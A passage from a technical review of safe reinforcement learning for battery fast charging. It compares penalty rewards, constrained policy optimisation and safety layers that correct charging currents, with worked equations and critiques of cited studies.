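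DDPG also gives the agent little reason to keep a margin from the limit. The critic's target, $r+\gamma Q'(s',\pi'(s'))$, uses the policy's next action without noise. The critic therefore estimates how well the policy would do after training, and the best policy by that estimate runs exactly along the limit. If the agent follows this policy while the noise is still on, about half of its steps at the limit will cross it. TD3 adds a little noise to the action in the target, which should favour some distance from the limit, but designers add that noise to smooth the value estimates and don't choose its size to match the exploration noise.

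The calculation fits voltage better than temperature. Voltage responds to each current almost at once, so one unlucky draw can push it over the limit. Temperature responds to the heat from many steps, so independent errors in the current partly cancel out. Some designers use noise that drifts slowly instead of jumping at each step. For the same margin, drifting noise causes crossings on fewer charges, but each crossing lasts longer, and the errors cancel less, which leaves the temperature less protected.

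### The early penalty-trained charger

Park and colleagues' 2020 study shows how these effects combine in a full simulation. They simulated a cell with a graphite anode and an NMC cathode, using a reduced version of the Doyle–Fuller–Newman model that treats each electrode as one spherical particle and adds equations for the electrolyte and the temperature. The DDPG agent had to charge the cell from an SOC of 0.3 to 0.8 within the 4.2 V and 47 °C limits, and it received the same penalties for time and heat as the agent in the two-state example.

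These penalties are large enough that a well-informed agent would avoid crossing the limits. The finished policies scored about −5 per charge, equivalent to roughly 50 steps of time penalties, so an agent would have to save the entire charging time to make up for a single step at one degree too hot. Any crossings must therefore come from gaps in what the agent has learned, or from noise.

From the first episode onwards, Park and colleagues ran test charges with the noise switched off and recorded the largest excess over each limit. The early policies exceeded the limits, but the excess shrank towards zero during training. Park and colleagues correctly attribute the early violations to the networks' random starting weights. However, the agent in the two-state example started with identical values everywhere and still crossed the limit, so careful initialisation alone would probably not have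 prevented the violations.

With the noise on, training charges levelled off at a score of about −10, while test charges reached about −5. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise. If the difference came entirely from violations, the noise added a penalty equivalent to exceeding the temperature limit by one degree for one step on every charge, even after the agent had learned the task. For a 50-step charge with a margin of two standard deviations, the noise calculation gives a 68% chance of at least one crossing.

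The charging time fell to about 45 minutes during training, and the finished policies took around 40 minutes when starting from 3.6 V and 27 °C. Charging at the maximum current of 1.8C throughout would take only about 17 minutes, so the limits kept the current below its maximum for much of the charge. The agent held the current constant at first, then the temperature, then the voltage. Control engineers had already obtained this pattern from detailed cell models, but the agent found it without a model. The agent also performed nearly as well when given only SOC and temperature (a score of −5.38) as when given all 61 internal variables (−4.69).

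This is a good result for the finished policy, but the largest excess in a noise-free test doesn't show how often the agent crossed a limit during training. *Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations* later counted violations during training with the same penalties and limits of 35 °C and 4.2 V. Over 3,000 simulated charges, DDPG averaged 4.45 violations per charge, or more than 13,000 in total. With a safety layer correcting its currents, the average was 0.394.

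### The same policy on an aged cell

Park and colleagues also tested the effect of cell ageing after training. They raised the film resistance and heat generation in the simulator, left the limits unchanged, and continued with the agents that had learned on the fresh cell.

| Agent's information | Old policy on the altered cell | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| SOC and temperature | −81.78 | −7.79 |
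| All 61 variables | −82.16 | −8.19 |

The old policies broke the limits at once. If time accounted for about 5 of the 82 points, the remaining 77 are equivalent to being one degree too hot for 15 steps. The policies broke the limits because the agents had learned so well. They had found the largest currents the fresh cell could take, and the altered cell could take less.

After relearning, the agents charged the altered cell without violations. Charging took 70 minutes instead of 45 because they had to keep a worse cell within the same limits. But the agents found the new safe currents the same way they had found the old ones, by crossing the limits and losing points. Park and colleagues show the first 100 episodes separately to make the adaptation visible. For a car that charges once a day, 100 episodes would take more than three months.

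The test is harsher than normal ageing because the cell changed all at once. A real cell wears gradually, so an agent that kept learning would cross the new limits slightly many times instead of failing badly once. Even so, the penalty could correct the policy only after the cell had become too hot or its voltage too high. The agent with all 61 variables adapted much faster than the agent with two, which Park and colleagues attribute to its having more network parameters. However, a real charger can't measure most of those variables.

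### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

The designer has to choose the size of a penalty in advance, and a poor choice can ruin the policy. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but constantly left the zone. When the coefficient was 5, it stayed inside the zone but never learned to earn any reward.

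Constrained optimisation avoids this guess. The designer sets a budget $d$ for the expected cost $J_C(\pi)$, such as the average number of degrees over the limit per charge, and the algorithm finds the right price. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\nu\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The number $\nu$ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it works as an adjustable penalty. After each round of training, the algorithm raises it if the policy spent more than the budget and lowers it if the policy spent less:

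$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\nu_k+\alpha_k\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big\}.$$

Suppose the budget is 0.1 degrees per charge, the learning rate $\alpha_k$ is 0.1, and the early policies average 2.1 degrees over the limit. The penalty starts at 0 and rises by 0.2 per round, so it takes 25 rounds to reach 5 points per degree. If each round uses ten charges to estimate the cost, the agent makes 250 charges before it faces the penalty that Park and colleagues imposed from the start. The penalty rises because violations happen, so this method can't prevent the early ones.

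Achiam and colleagues observed this problem in a robot that stayed roughly within its budget until it learned to run, at about round 350. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. A charger might behave similarly if it charged slowly for a few hundred cycles and then discovered a faster profile. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the budget but substantially reduced their reward. Only the policy at the end of training has to satisfy the constraint.

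Their own method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is meant to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget as well. It doesn't wait for the multiplier to catch up. Before each update, it estimates what the change would do to both reward and cost, and it chooses the best change that it expects to stay within the budget:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

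The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent can expect from action $a$ compared with its usual behaviour, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the extra expected cost. Both expectations use the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new one would choose. The last condition limits how differently the two policies may act, because estimates from the old policy's experience become unreliable if the new policy differs too much. If no nearby policy stays within the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost.

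In the experiments, CPO took the cost almost directly to the budget and held it there, while the multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this performance. Achiam and colleagues show that, in the worst case,

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage that the new policy has in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and, for illustration, $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the new policy's actions add just 0.01 degrees of expected excess in the worst state, the bound allows 14 degrees above the budget. The theory also assumes that the starting policy is already within the budget, which a network with random weights may not be.

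The larger problem for a battery is that the budget limits only the average rate of violations, so it still permits individual ones. If the budget allows a crossing on one charge in twenty, a policy that satisfies the constraint can still cross the limit 15 times in 300 charges. It will probably use most of this allowance, because currents near the limit charge the battery faster. This is reasonable for gradual wear, but a designer would want a budget of zero for lithium plating severe enough to leave dendrites.

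### What happens with a budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, study exactly this case. They require that a policy never enters a state with a positive cost:

$$\mathbb P_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\exists\,t:\;c(s_t)>0\big]=0,$$

where $\tau$ is one run of the policy $\pi$. Costs can't be negative, so an average cost of zero leaves no room for even one violation. This closes the gap in the usual constraint, at least on paper.

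The older algorithms work badly when no constraint violation is allowed ($d=0$). The Lagrange multiplier can then never fall, because a policy's total violation can't be less than zero. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it climbs too high, the agent stays overcautious.

CPO has a different difficulty. As long as any violations remain, its updates tend to be recovery steps that ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which the only way to earn reward passes through a state where one of two actions is unsafe. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. The quickest way for CPO to reduce violations is to stop entering the state, so it never learns to take the safe action there. The equivalent mistake in charging would be never to warm the cell, when a better policy would warm it and then cut the current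 in time.

Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, asks for less at each update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost that the agent could reach in one update without changing its policy too much. The new policy must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big).$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ is 0.75. If the current cost is 8 and the lowest reachable cost is 4, the update has to bring the cost down to 5, and the agent can use the remaining freedom to raise its reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that with exact calculations and a finite number of states, the cost converges to the lowest possible value and the reward to the best available at that cost. The proof doesn't apply to the working version, which relies on estimates from a limited number of runs.

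They compared it with ten other algorithms on seven simulated robot tasks, training each for 20 million steps. At one step every 20 seconds, that would take nearly 13 years of continuous charging. The table gives the share of episodes with no violations near the end of training, then the average reward, with any episode that had a violation counted as zero. TRPO-Lagrangian is a version of the multiplier method.

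| Algorithm | Car Circle | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.99; 7.5 | 0.66; 1.4 | 1.0; 860 |
| CPO | 0.99; 0.96 | 0.82; −0.73 | 1.0; 880 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81; 11 | 0.75; 0.23 | 0.60; 72 |

On the Goal task, where a robot car has to reach targets while avoiding hazards, SB-TRPO still had a violation in about one episode in three. CPO was safer but had a negative reward, so it had learned little of the task. Across all seven tasks, between 66% and 100% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violations.

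The Hopper task is probably a closer comparison for a battery, because the robot has to keep one measurable quantity, its speed, below a limit. Both SB-TRPO and CPO did this almost perfectly. A charger with good voltage and temperature measurements might therefore do much better than the Goal results suggest. But lithium plating is harder to detect than speed, and an agent that gets no signal when it causes damage can't learn to reduce it.

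These results also concern the trained policy. Wagner and colleagues assume training happens in simulation or somewhere that can contain the violations, and they leave safe exploration outside their scope. They recommend adding safeguards even when the trained policy goes into use. An algorithm with a violation budget of zero can still commit thousands of violations before it gets near that budget, because it has to run a policy to estimate how much that policy violates the limits.

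Raising the budget is a poor solution. When Wagner and colleagues allowed the older algorithms a cost of 15 per episode, they used the allowance on the easier tasks and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, the algorithms earned modestly more reward but were again clearly less safe.

### When penalties are enough

Penalties are better than these problems suggest. They are simple to implement because the designer only adds a term or two to the reward. They need no model of the cell, yet Park and colleagues' agent learned a charging pattern that control engineers needed detailed models to derive. If violations during training do no harm, their number hardly matters, and the designer can judge only the finished policy.

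Coppola and colleagues give their agent a large negative reward if it breaks a safety limit and a large positive one if it reaches the target SOC safely. Either event ends the episode, and the simulator starts again with an undamaged cell. The size of the negative reward matters because ending an episode early also ends the time penalties. If the scheme used Park and colleagues' penalty values, an agent with 50 steps left would avoid losing 5 points by crossing a limit immediately, so the penalty for failure would have to be much larger than that.

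Penalties also suit harm that increases gradually. Film growth on the anode has no threshold temperature, so a small penalty for each degree approximates the damage reasonably well. Yuan and colleagues' reward, for example, includes a voltage penalty that changes with the cell's state of health.

*Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) uses penalties for wear and a separate filter for safety. A language model proposes the charging action, and the filter checks each valid proposal before the simulator carries it out. The agent earns 0.15 points for each 0.01 of SOC. It loses 0.2 points for every degree above 25 °C, as well as points for estimated capacity loss. It also loses 2 points each time the filter corrects it, which encourages it to propose safe actions itself.

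The training method for that agent, called GRPO, depends heavily on simulation. It takes several candidate actions for the same battery state, tries each for one step, and scores them against their own average:

$$\hat A_{i,g}=\frac{r_{i,g}-\bar r_i}{\sigma_{r,i}}.$$

Here $r_{i,g}$ is the reward for candidate $g$ in state $i$. The formula subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar r_i$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_{r,i}$. The agent then becomes more likely to choose the candidates with above-average rewards. This comparison isn't possible on a real cell, because trying the first candidate leaves the cell a little fuller and warmer.

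## Can each charging current be corrected before it is applied?

A safety layer checks each current the policy proposes before the battery receives it, whereas a penalty reaches the agent only after the cell has overheated. The layer predicts the current's effect on the battery over the next step. If the predicted effect exceeds a limit, the layer replaces the current with the nearest one predicted to be safe. Even when the policy is poor, as it usually is early in training, the battery receives only currents predicted to be safe.

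Battery researchers borrowed their version of this layer from Dalal and colleagues, who designed it with data-centre cooling and robots in mind. It requires a model only of how the next action will change each quantity that has a limit, not of the whole system.

### Predicting one step ahead

The prediction is a straight line in the action:

$$\bar c_i(s')\approx \bar c_i(s)+g(s;w_i)^\top a.$$

Here $\bar c_i(s)$ is the present value of safety signal $i$, such as the temperature, and $\bar c_i(s')$ is its value one step later. The action is $a$, and $g$ is a small neural network with weights $w_i$ that takes the state as input and outputs the signal's sensitivity to the action. For a battery with a single charging current, $g$ outputs one number, for example 0.05 °C per ampere. This number can differ between a cool cell and a hot one, but in any given state, doubling the current doubles the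 predicted temperature rise.

To find the weights, Dalal and colleagues collected a set $D$ of single steps (state, action, next state) and minimised the squared error of the prediction:

$$\min_{w_i}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\Big(\bar c_i(s')-\bar c_i(s)-g(s;w_i)^\top a\Big)^2.$$

This warm-up data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, run before the agent began to learn. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough. Holding one random action for a whole episode made the predictions more accurate but the layer less effective. A constant-current charge closely resembles such an episode, so a company's existing charging logs may be poor warm-up data even if a network fits them very well.

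Once it has $g$, the layer looks for the permitted action closest to the policy's choice $\mu(s)$:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a \tfrac12\|a-\mu(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_i(s)+g(s;w_i)^\top a\le C_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Suppose only one limit matters. If the proposal already keeps it, the layer changes nothing. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. The shortest path from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle, which here is the direction of $g$, so $a^*=\mu-\lambda g$ for some positive $\lambda$. Putting this into $\bar c+g^\top a^*=C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

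$$\lambda=\left[\frac{g^\top\mu+\bar c-C}{g^\top g}\right]^+,\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda g.$$

The plus sign outside the bracket replaces negative values with zero, which covers the case where no correction is needed.

For example, take a cell at 44.2 °C with a limit of 45 °C and a sensitivity of 0.05 °C per ampere. The policy outputs 30 A, so the predicted temperature is $44.2+0.05\times30=45.7$ °C, which is 0.7 °C above the limit. Then $\lambda=0.7/0.05^2=280$, and the corrected current is $30-280\times0.05=16$ A, which lowers the predicted temperature to exactly 45 °C.

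With a single current that raises the signal, all of this reduces to

$$a^*=\min\Big\{\mu,\ \frac{C-\bar c}{g}\Big\}.$$

This is the selector rule that Taghavian and colleagues analysed, except that the layer learns the sensitivity from data. For a single current, what is new is mostly this learning, since Dalal and colleagues built the method for systems with several actions at once, where the nearest safe action is less obvious.

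The linear model's correction takes three lines of code. A more general network, which took the state and action together and could model nonlinear effects of the action, also corrected unsafe actions. However, each correction required a separate run of gradient descent, which had step sizes and penalty weights to tune and might not find the best correction.

The algorithm must add exploration noise before the layer corrects the current. If it added 1.25 A of noise to the corrected 16 A, the predicted temperature would be 45.06 °C, and the noise would have undone the correction.

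The correction also affects what the agent learns. In the example, proposals of 30 A and 40 A both become 16 A and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the smaller one. The agent's policy can therefore remain unsafe after training, and a charger that relies on the layer must always keep it on. In a task with two thrusters, however, Dalal and colleagues found that their agents gradually needed fewer corrections. A correction away from a wall in that task leaves movement along the wall free, so different proposals still lead to different results.

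### When two limits matter at once

The closed formula assumes that at most one limit is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues considered this reasonable for an object moving among walls, because usually one wall is closest. A charging cell can be close to its voltage and temperature ceilings at the same time, but the assumption still seems harmless because there is only one current to set, and the stricter limit determines it.

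The formula can pick the wrong limit. It computes a $\lambda$ for each limit and uses the largest, but $\lambda$ depends on the units of the signal. Suppose that in the example the voltage is 0.26 V below its limit and rises by 0.01 V per ampere. The voltage limit then allows 26 A, while the temperature limit allows 16 A. For the proposed 30 A, $\lambda$ is $0.04/0.01^2=400$ for voltage and 280 for temperature. The formula therefore corrects for voltage and applies 26 A, which takes the predicted temperature above its limit, to 45.5 °C.

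The published proof does not account for this because it assumes that if the *corrected* action satisfies a limit, the *proposed* action did too. Dalal and colleagues measured all their limits in the same unit of distance, which makes the error less likely. In a charger, the designer can easily fix the problem by computing the current each limit allows and taking the smallest.

For several actions, Dalal and colleagues suggest either trying each combination of active limits, which is practical if there are few, or training one network on the tightest limit. They tried the second approach with two limits in their simplest task and left larger numbers of limits to later work.

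### What the original tests counted

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent steered a ball towards a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it flew a spaceship to a target between walls. They ran each task ten times with different random seeds, and the agent with the safety layer never hit a boundary. Plain DDPG and DDPG with penalties near the walls both hit boundaries often. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, but the number of violations showed no clear pattern across widths and never came close to zero.

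The agents with the layer also learned faster. Hitting a wall ended the episode, and the spaceship tasks gave a reward only at the target, so an agent that kept crashing rarely received one. Plain DDPG never learned these tasks. Part of the layer's advantage therefore comes from tasks in which a violation ends the episode before the agent can earn a reward.

Two details made zero violations easier to achieve. First, the layer began correcting the ball 0.1 from each end of a space one unit wide, so its predictions could be somewhat wrong without a collision. This suggests giving a battery's layer a limit of, say, 43 °C when the real limit is 45 °C. Second, the plotted violations come from evaluation episodes, which alternated with training episodes. For a battery, this matters more than the margin, because an agent can also damage a cell during training charges.

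### The layer on a simulated battery

Trimboli, Avila and Antonelli (2023), in *Electric vehicle battery charging with safe-RL*, added this layer to a DDPG charger. They simulated a lithium-iron-phosphate cell as an electrical circuit with a voltage source, a resistor and two resistor-capacitor pairs. The circuit's values depend on the core temperature, and a second set of equations calculates the core and surface temperatures.

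The model also ages. Its SOH falls according to

$$\frac{dSOH}{dt}=-\frac{|I(t)|}{2\,N(c,T_c)\,C_{\text{bat}}},$$

where $C_{\text{bat}}$ is the capacity and $N$ is a number of cycles that depends on the C-rate $c$ and the core temperature $T_c$. A full charge and discharge moves $2C_{\text{bat}}$ through the cell, so SOH drops by $1/N$ per cycle. It seems to measure the share of the cell's life that remains, with the end of life at a 20% loss of capacity. On that reading, an SOH of 0.4 means a worn cell that has lost about 12% of its capacity, whereas Yuan and colleagues would use the same number for a cell that had lost 60%.

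Trimboli and colleagues added a random process to the thermal model, so the SOC follows a somewhat different course from charge to charge. The process represents differences between cells that the equations leave out, and they don't claim that real cells behave randomly.

Each charge started at an SOC of 0.3 and an ambient temperature of 25 °C, with currents up to 46 A and a temperature limit of 45 °C. The reward for each step was $SOC-1$, so the agent lost fewer points as the cell filled. The experiment compared four agents: plain DDPG, DDPG with a safety layer, and two versions of DDPG with an added penalty for coming too close to the temperature limit. The penalty margins were 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the full range from 5 to 45 °C, which would make them about 2 and 5 degrees.

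| Learner | Charges with a violation | Steps to full charge | Final SOH, from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 30.96% | 154 | 0.40 |
| DDPG, penalty margin 0.05 | 9.09% | 206 | 0.49 |
| DDPG, penalty margin 0.12 | 1.52% | 251 | 0.53 |
| DDPG with safety layer | 0% | 174 | 0.86 |

With penalties, reducing violations made charging slower. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.12 removed most of the remaining violations but added 45 steps to each charge. The safety layer removed all violations and needed only 13% more steps than the unrestricted agent. Its charges ran close to the temperature ceiling, where the fastest safe charge should be, while the agent with the 0.12 margin reduced its current much earlier.

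Each learner trained for 600,000 steps. If the average charge lengths in the table held throughout training, plain DDPG would have made about 3,900 charges and overheated the cell in 1,200 of them. The agent with the wide margin would have overheated it about 36 times. The agent with the layer would have made about 3,400 charges without overheating it.

But the comparison with penalties is weaker than it looks because the penalty was small. A step above the margin earned −1, while a step at an SOC of 0.3 earned −0.7 without any penalty. An agent trained with a penalty as heavy as Park and colleagues' would probably have crossed the ceiling less often than these two.

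The SOH column is stranger. The wide-margin agent's cell lost 0.37 of its SOH and the safety-layer agent's cell lost 0.04, even though the wide-margin agent used a lower current and kept its cell cooler. In this ageing model, lower current and lower temperature should both preserve the cell. The table gives SOH "at convergence", so perhaps the safety layer helped its agent converge after far fewer charges. That would be a real benefit, since training would wear the cell less, but it would not mean that each charge did a ninth of the damage. Trimboli and colleagues don't list how many charges each agent had made by then, so the safety-layer agent's SOH of 0.86 is weak evidence of gentler charging.

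### When the counting began

The layer needs warm-up data before it can correct currents. Trimboli and colleagues followed Dalal and colleagues in collecting this data by applying random currents, in episodes that ended at a time limit or at a violation. The simulated cell had no protection during these episodes. The 0% therefore applies only to learning after the warm-up, and a real cell would have gone through the same unprotected warm-up.

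The warm-up took 30,000 steps, which is few compared with the 600,000 training steps. But each episode lasted at most 300 steps, so the warm-up needed at least 100 episodes, which is a lot compared with the life of a car battery. At one charge a day, a car would go through more than three months of random charging before the safe part began.

How often the cell overheated during the warm-up is unknown. Heat from resistance grows with the square of the current, so currents drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 46 A produce on average a third of the heat of a constant 46 A. The warm-up may therefore have heated the cell less than plain DDPG did. But if the random currents rarely brought the cell near 45 °C, the network had little data from the temperatures at which the layer must correct the current. Starting some episodes with a hot cell, which the method's random starting states allow,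 would supply that data but also make violations more likely.

Dalal and colleagues partly address the risk of exceeding limits during the warm-up by pointing to the backup controls of real plants, which take over when a system nears its limit. Ending an episode in the simulator represents this takeover. If the backup acts early enough, only some time is lost during the warm-up. A battery management system could provide this backup for voltage, and reasonably well for temperature, but not for lithium plating.

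It is also unclear whether the counted part was measured during or after training. The text of the battery study describes its figures as measurements from the learning phase, but the table's title calls them data after training. If the title is right, the zero count does not cover exploration. The figures more likely come from the learning phase, given the study's stated aim and the reported instability of the penalty-trained agents early on.

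### How wrong can the prediction be?

A safety layer applies the largest current predicted to be safe, so any underestimate of the heating causes a violation. Suppose the true sensitivity in the worked example is 0.06 °C per ampere instead of 0.05. The corrected current of 16 A then heats the cell to 45.16 °C. The overshoot is 20% of the 0.8 °C that remained below the ceiling, so it is smaller when the cell approaches the ceiling in smaller steps. *Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols* (2024) therefore replaces the single prediction with a model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

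The straight line itself is a source of error, because resistive heating follows a curve. Ignoring cooling, write the temperature rise in one step as $\alpha I^2$. If the warm-up currents are spread evenly from 0 to $I_{\max}$, the straight line that fits them best has the slope

$$g=\alpha\,\frac{\mathbb E[I^3]}{\mathbb E[I^2]}=\alpha\,\frac{I_{\max}^3/4}{I_{\max}^2/3}=\tfrac34\,\alpha I_{\max}.$$

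The line overestimates the heating for currents below three quarters of the maximum (34.5 A for a maximum of 46 A) and underestimates it above that. With $g=0.05$, the corrected 16 A would warm the cell by only 0.4 °C, half of what the layer predicts, so the layer restricts the current more than necessary just below the ceiling. A couple of degrees further down, it restricts the current too little. At 42.7 °C, it would allow the full 46 A with a predicted temperature of 45.0 °C, but the cell would reach 45.8 °C. Shorter steps make both errors smaller.

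Cooling also makes the layer more cautious. The formula has no constant term, so at zero current it always predicts an unchanged temperature, although a cell at 44 °C in a room at 25 °C would cool. Suppose heating and cooling balance at 16 A. The cell in the example then stays at 44.2 °C, the layer allows 16 A again at the next step, and the temperature never reaches 45 °C. This 0.8-degree margin is unintended, but a similar margin may have helped the battery charger achieve zero violations.

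Looking only one step ahead is a problem if the effects of a current arrive late. Trimboli and colleagues mostly avoid this by applying their safety limit to the mean of the core and surface temperatures. Heat moving from the core to the surface barely changes that mean, so cutting the current stops it from rising almost at once. A real charger measures the surface temperature, which can keep rising after the cut. The mean also understates the temperature of the hottest part of the cell. If the core is 8 degrees hotter than the surface, a mean of 45 °C puts the core at 49 °C.

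The study lists a cell capacity of 2,300 Ah and a maximum current of 46 A, which can't both be right. They imply a maximum rate of 0.02C, at which charging from an SOC of 0.3 to full would take 35 hours and each of the 154 steps would last almost 14 minutes. Trimboli and colleagues probably simulated a cell of 2.3 Ah, or 2,300 mAh, for which the same charge takes about two minutes at 46 A and each step lasts about a second.

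However, if the cell's capacity is 2.3 Ah, the result looks less reassuring, because 46 A is 20C. Even with the safety layer, the agent would charge the cell at an average of around 15C. Huang and colleagues found clear lithium plating at 2C and 3C in their small cells. Their cells had a different cathode, and some cells tolerate much higher rates than others, but the simulated circuit doesn't model anode potential and so can't show plating in any cell. The reported count of zero violations covers only temperature.

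The test used no hardware, and Trimboli and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their paper also misprints the correction formula, so anyone repeating the test will need the version from Dalal and colleagues.

### A layer that learns on the job

The 2025 study *Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations* omits the warm-up. Its safety network starts with random weights and learns alongside the DDPG agent, so its violation count starts with the first charge. The study reports an average of 0.394 violations per charge, or nearly 1,200 over the whole of training, and claims only "minimal violations". This average is worse than zero but easier to interpret, because it includes violations that occur while the safety network is still learning.

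According to the paper's plots, the agent with the layer never exceeded the 35 °C temperature limit in training, so the remaining violations must have been of the 4.2 V voltage limit. This is surprising because voltage should be easier than temperature to correct within a step.

The network's design may explain this. It is trained to output 1 if the temperature or voltage has reached its ceiling and 0 otherwise, so it never learns how many volts or degrees an extra ampere adds. The layer then solves a quadratic programme (it minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits) in which the current multiplied by the network's output must stay below a threshold derived from a current limit of 4.2 A. An output close to 0 allows nearly any current, while an output close to 1 requires the current to stay under the threshold, whether or not a current of that size would still push the voltage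 over 4.2 V.

The agent with the layer was also faster, reaching 80% charge in an average of 17.86 minutes during training, against 23.89 for plain DDPG. Its average score per charge was −4.93, against −59.4. Plain DDPG had evidently not learned the task well, though, and a better-trained baseline would probably narrow the gap. Dalal and colleagues also found the agent with the layer both safer and better-performing in their spaceship tasks.

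After training, the researchers tested both agents on two cells with different parameters and starting conditions. The protected agent stayed within both limits and reached 80% in 15 and 16 minutes, while plain DDPG took 20 minutes or more and became too hot. The cell in the first test started at 0 °C. Charging a nearly empty cell to 80% in 15 minutes requires an average of about 3C, and Huang and colleagues covered a real anode in lithium with three charges at 1C at that temperature. The simulation still counts such a charge as safe because it stays below 35 °C and 4.2 V, the only limits the safety layer enforces.

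Although the study's title mentions balancing (bringing all the cells of a pack to the same SOC), its results are better read as another test of fast charging under limits. The agent observes one temperature, one voltage and one SOC, and sets one current, so it can't send more charge to a weak cell than to a strong one.

### Fixed rules in place of a learned prediction

A safety layer can consist entirely of fixed rules. The filter in *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* caps the charging rate at 1.5C, restricts the voltage range of each action to 2.5–4.2 V, and ends the charge at 60 °C. These rules need no warm-up data, so they apply from the first step.

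In the simulated tests, the recorded peak temperature stayed at or below 60 °C for all of the agent's actions. That limit is 15 °C higher than the one in the 2023 battery study, so staying within it is not a demanding test. The voltage did exceed its limit, in some configurations more often than under CC-CV charging with the same filter. The researchers point out that limiting the requested action does not keep the response within limits at every moment.

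A cell that is below the voltage limit when an action starts can exceed it before the action ends. The language model first learned from rule-based examples that hold each current for two minutes, which at 1.5C adds 0.05 to the SOC. In the simple model, where the resting voltage rises by 0.5 V between empty and full, this adds 0.025 V, so a cell that starts the action at 4.18 V finishes it above 4.2 V. The researchers recommend checking the voltage while an action runs as well as before it starts. An ordinary BMS already does this, which is a good reason to keep one beneath any learned charger.

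### When the harm falls on the grid

Charging many cars at once moves part of the danger from the cells to the power supply. *DuMES* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to schedule a simulated station with 20 chargers of up to 30 kW each, solar panels and a storage battery. The chargers can also draw power from the cars. If all 20 cars charge at full power after the morning rush, they need a total of 600 kW, which may overload the local network.

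The agent proposes a power level for each charger, and two layers of rules check the proposals. One protects the car batteries from overcharging and from running too low. It starts from a power $P(0)$ and moves it step by step towards the agent's choice:

$$P(k+1)=P(k)+\rho\,\big(P^{\text{agent}}-P(k)\big).$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and a proposal of 30 kW, the power rises from zero to 15 kW, then 22.5 kW, then 26.25 kW. After each step, the layer predicts the battery's energy and sets $\rho$ to zero as soon as the prediction nears the upper or lower limit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose this gradual approach over a hard cut because they expected it to make learning smoother.

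The other layer monitors the station's total power. If the total gets too close to the limit, the layer reduces the power of the cars with the most slack, which is the time until a car leaves minus the time it still needs to charge at full power. A typical car in the simulation arrives with 20% of its 50 kWh battery filled and stays for six hours. At 30 kW and 91% efficiency, it needs about an hour and a half to fill up, which leaves about four and a half hours of slack. This slack lets the layer flatten a peak without sending drivers away with empty batteries.

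Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the system with PPO, a common learning algorithm, without the layers. They simulated arrivals in a residential area, a commercial area, an office area and a place with steady traffic all day. Plain PPO exceeded the power limit in the commercial and office areas, where many cars arrive together, while the version with the layers stayed within it in all four. In a separate stress test with crowded arrivals, plain PPO discharged some cars below the permitted minimum and even to negative energy, which is possible only in a simulator. The layers kept all 20 cars within range. However, the version with the layers satisfied fewer drivers than a simple rule that charged every car at full power in its last three hours.

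The reward also penalizes the difference between the proposed and the corrected power. This encourages the agent to propose safe values itself, which a safety layer alone doesn't do. Training converged after about 254,000 steps, compared with 309,000 for plain PPO.

The rules in *DuMES* work from the first step because the station can calculate their effects in advance. Total power is a sum, and a battery's new energy is its old energy plus what flows in. *DuMES* does not model cell temperature or voltage, so its layers could allow a schedule that overheats a cell. The heating per ampere has to come from measurements of that cell, and those measurements go out of date.

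## What if the battery ages or the temperature around it changes?

A safety layer relies on past measurements to estimate how much the next current will heat the cell. An old cell heats up more than a new one at the same current, and any cell loses less heat in a warm garage than in a cold one.

The size of the effect follows from a standard heat balance, which Coppola and colleagues use in their simulations:

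$$m c_p\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_{\text{amb}}-T}{R_{\text{th}}}+q.$$

Here $m$ is the cell's mass, $c_p$ its heat capacity, $T_{\text{amb}}$ the temperature of the surroundings, $R_{\text{th}}$ the resistance to heat flowing out, and $q$ the heat generated inside. If nearly all of that heat comes from electrical resistance $R$, then $q=I^2R$, and the current that holds the cell exactly at its ceiling is

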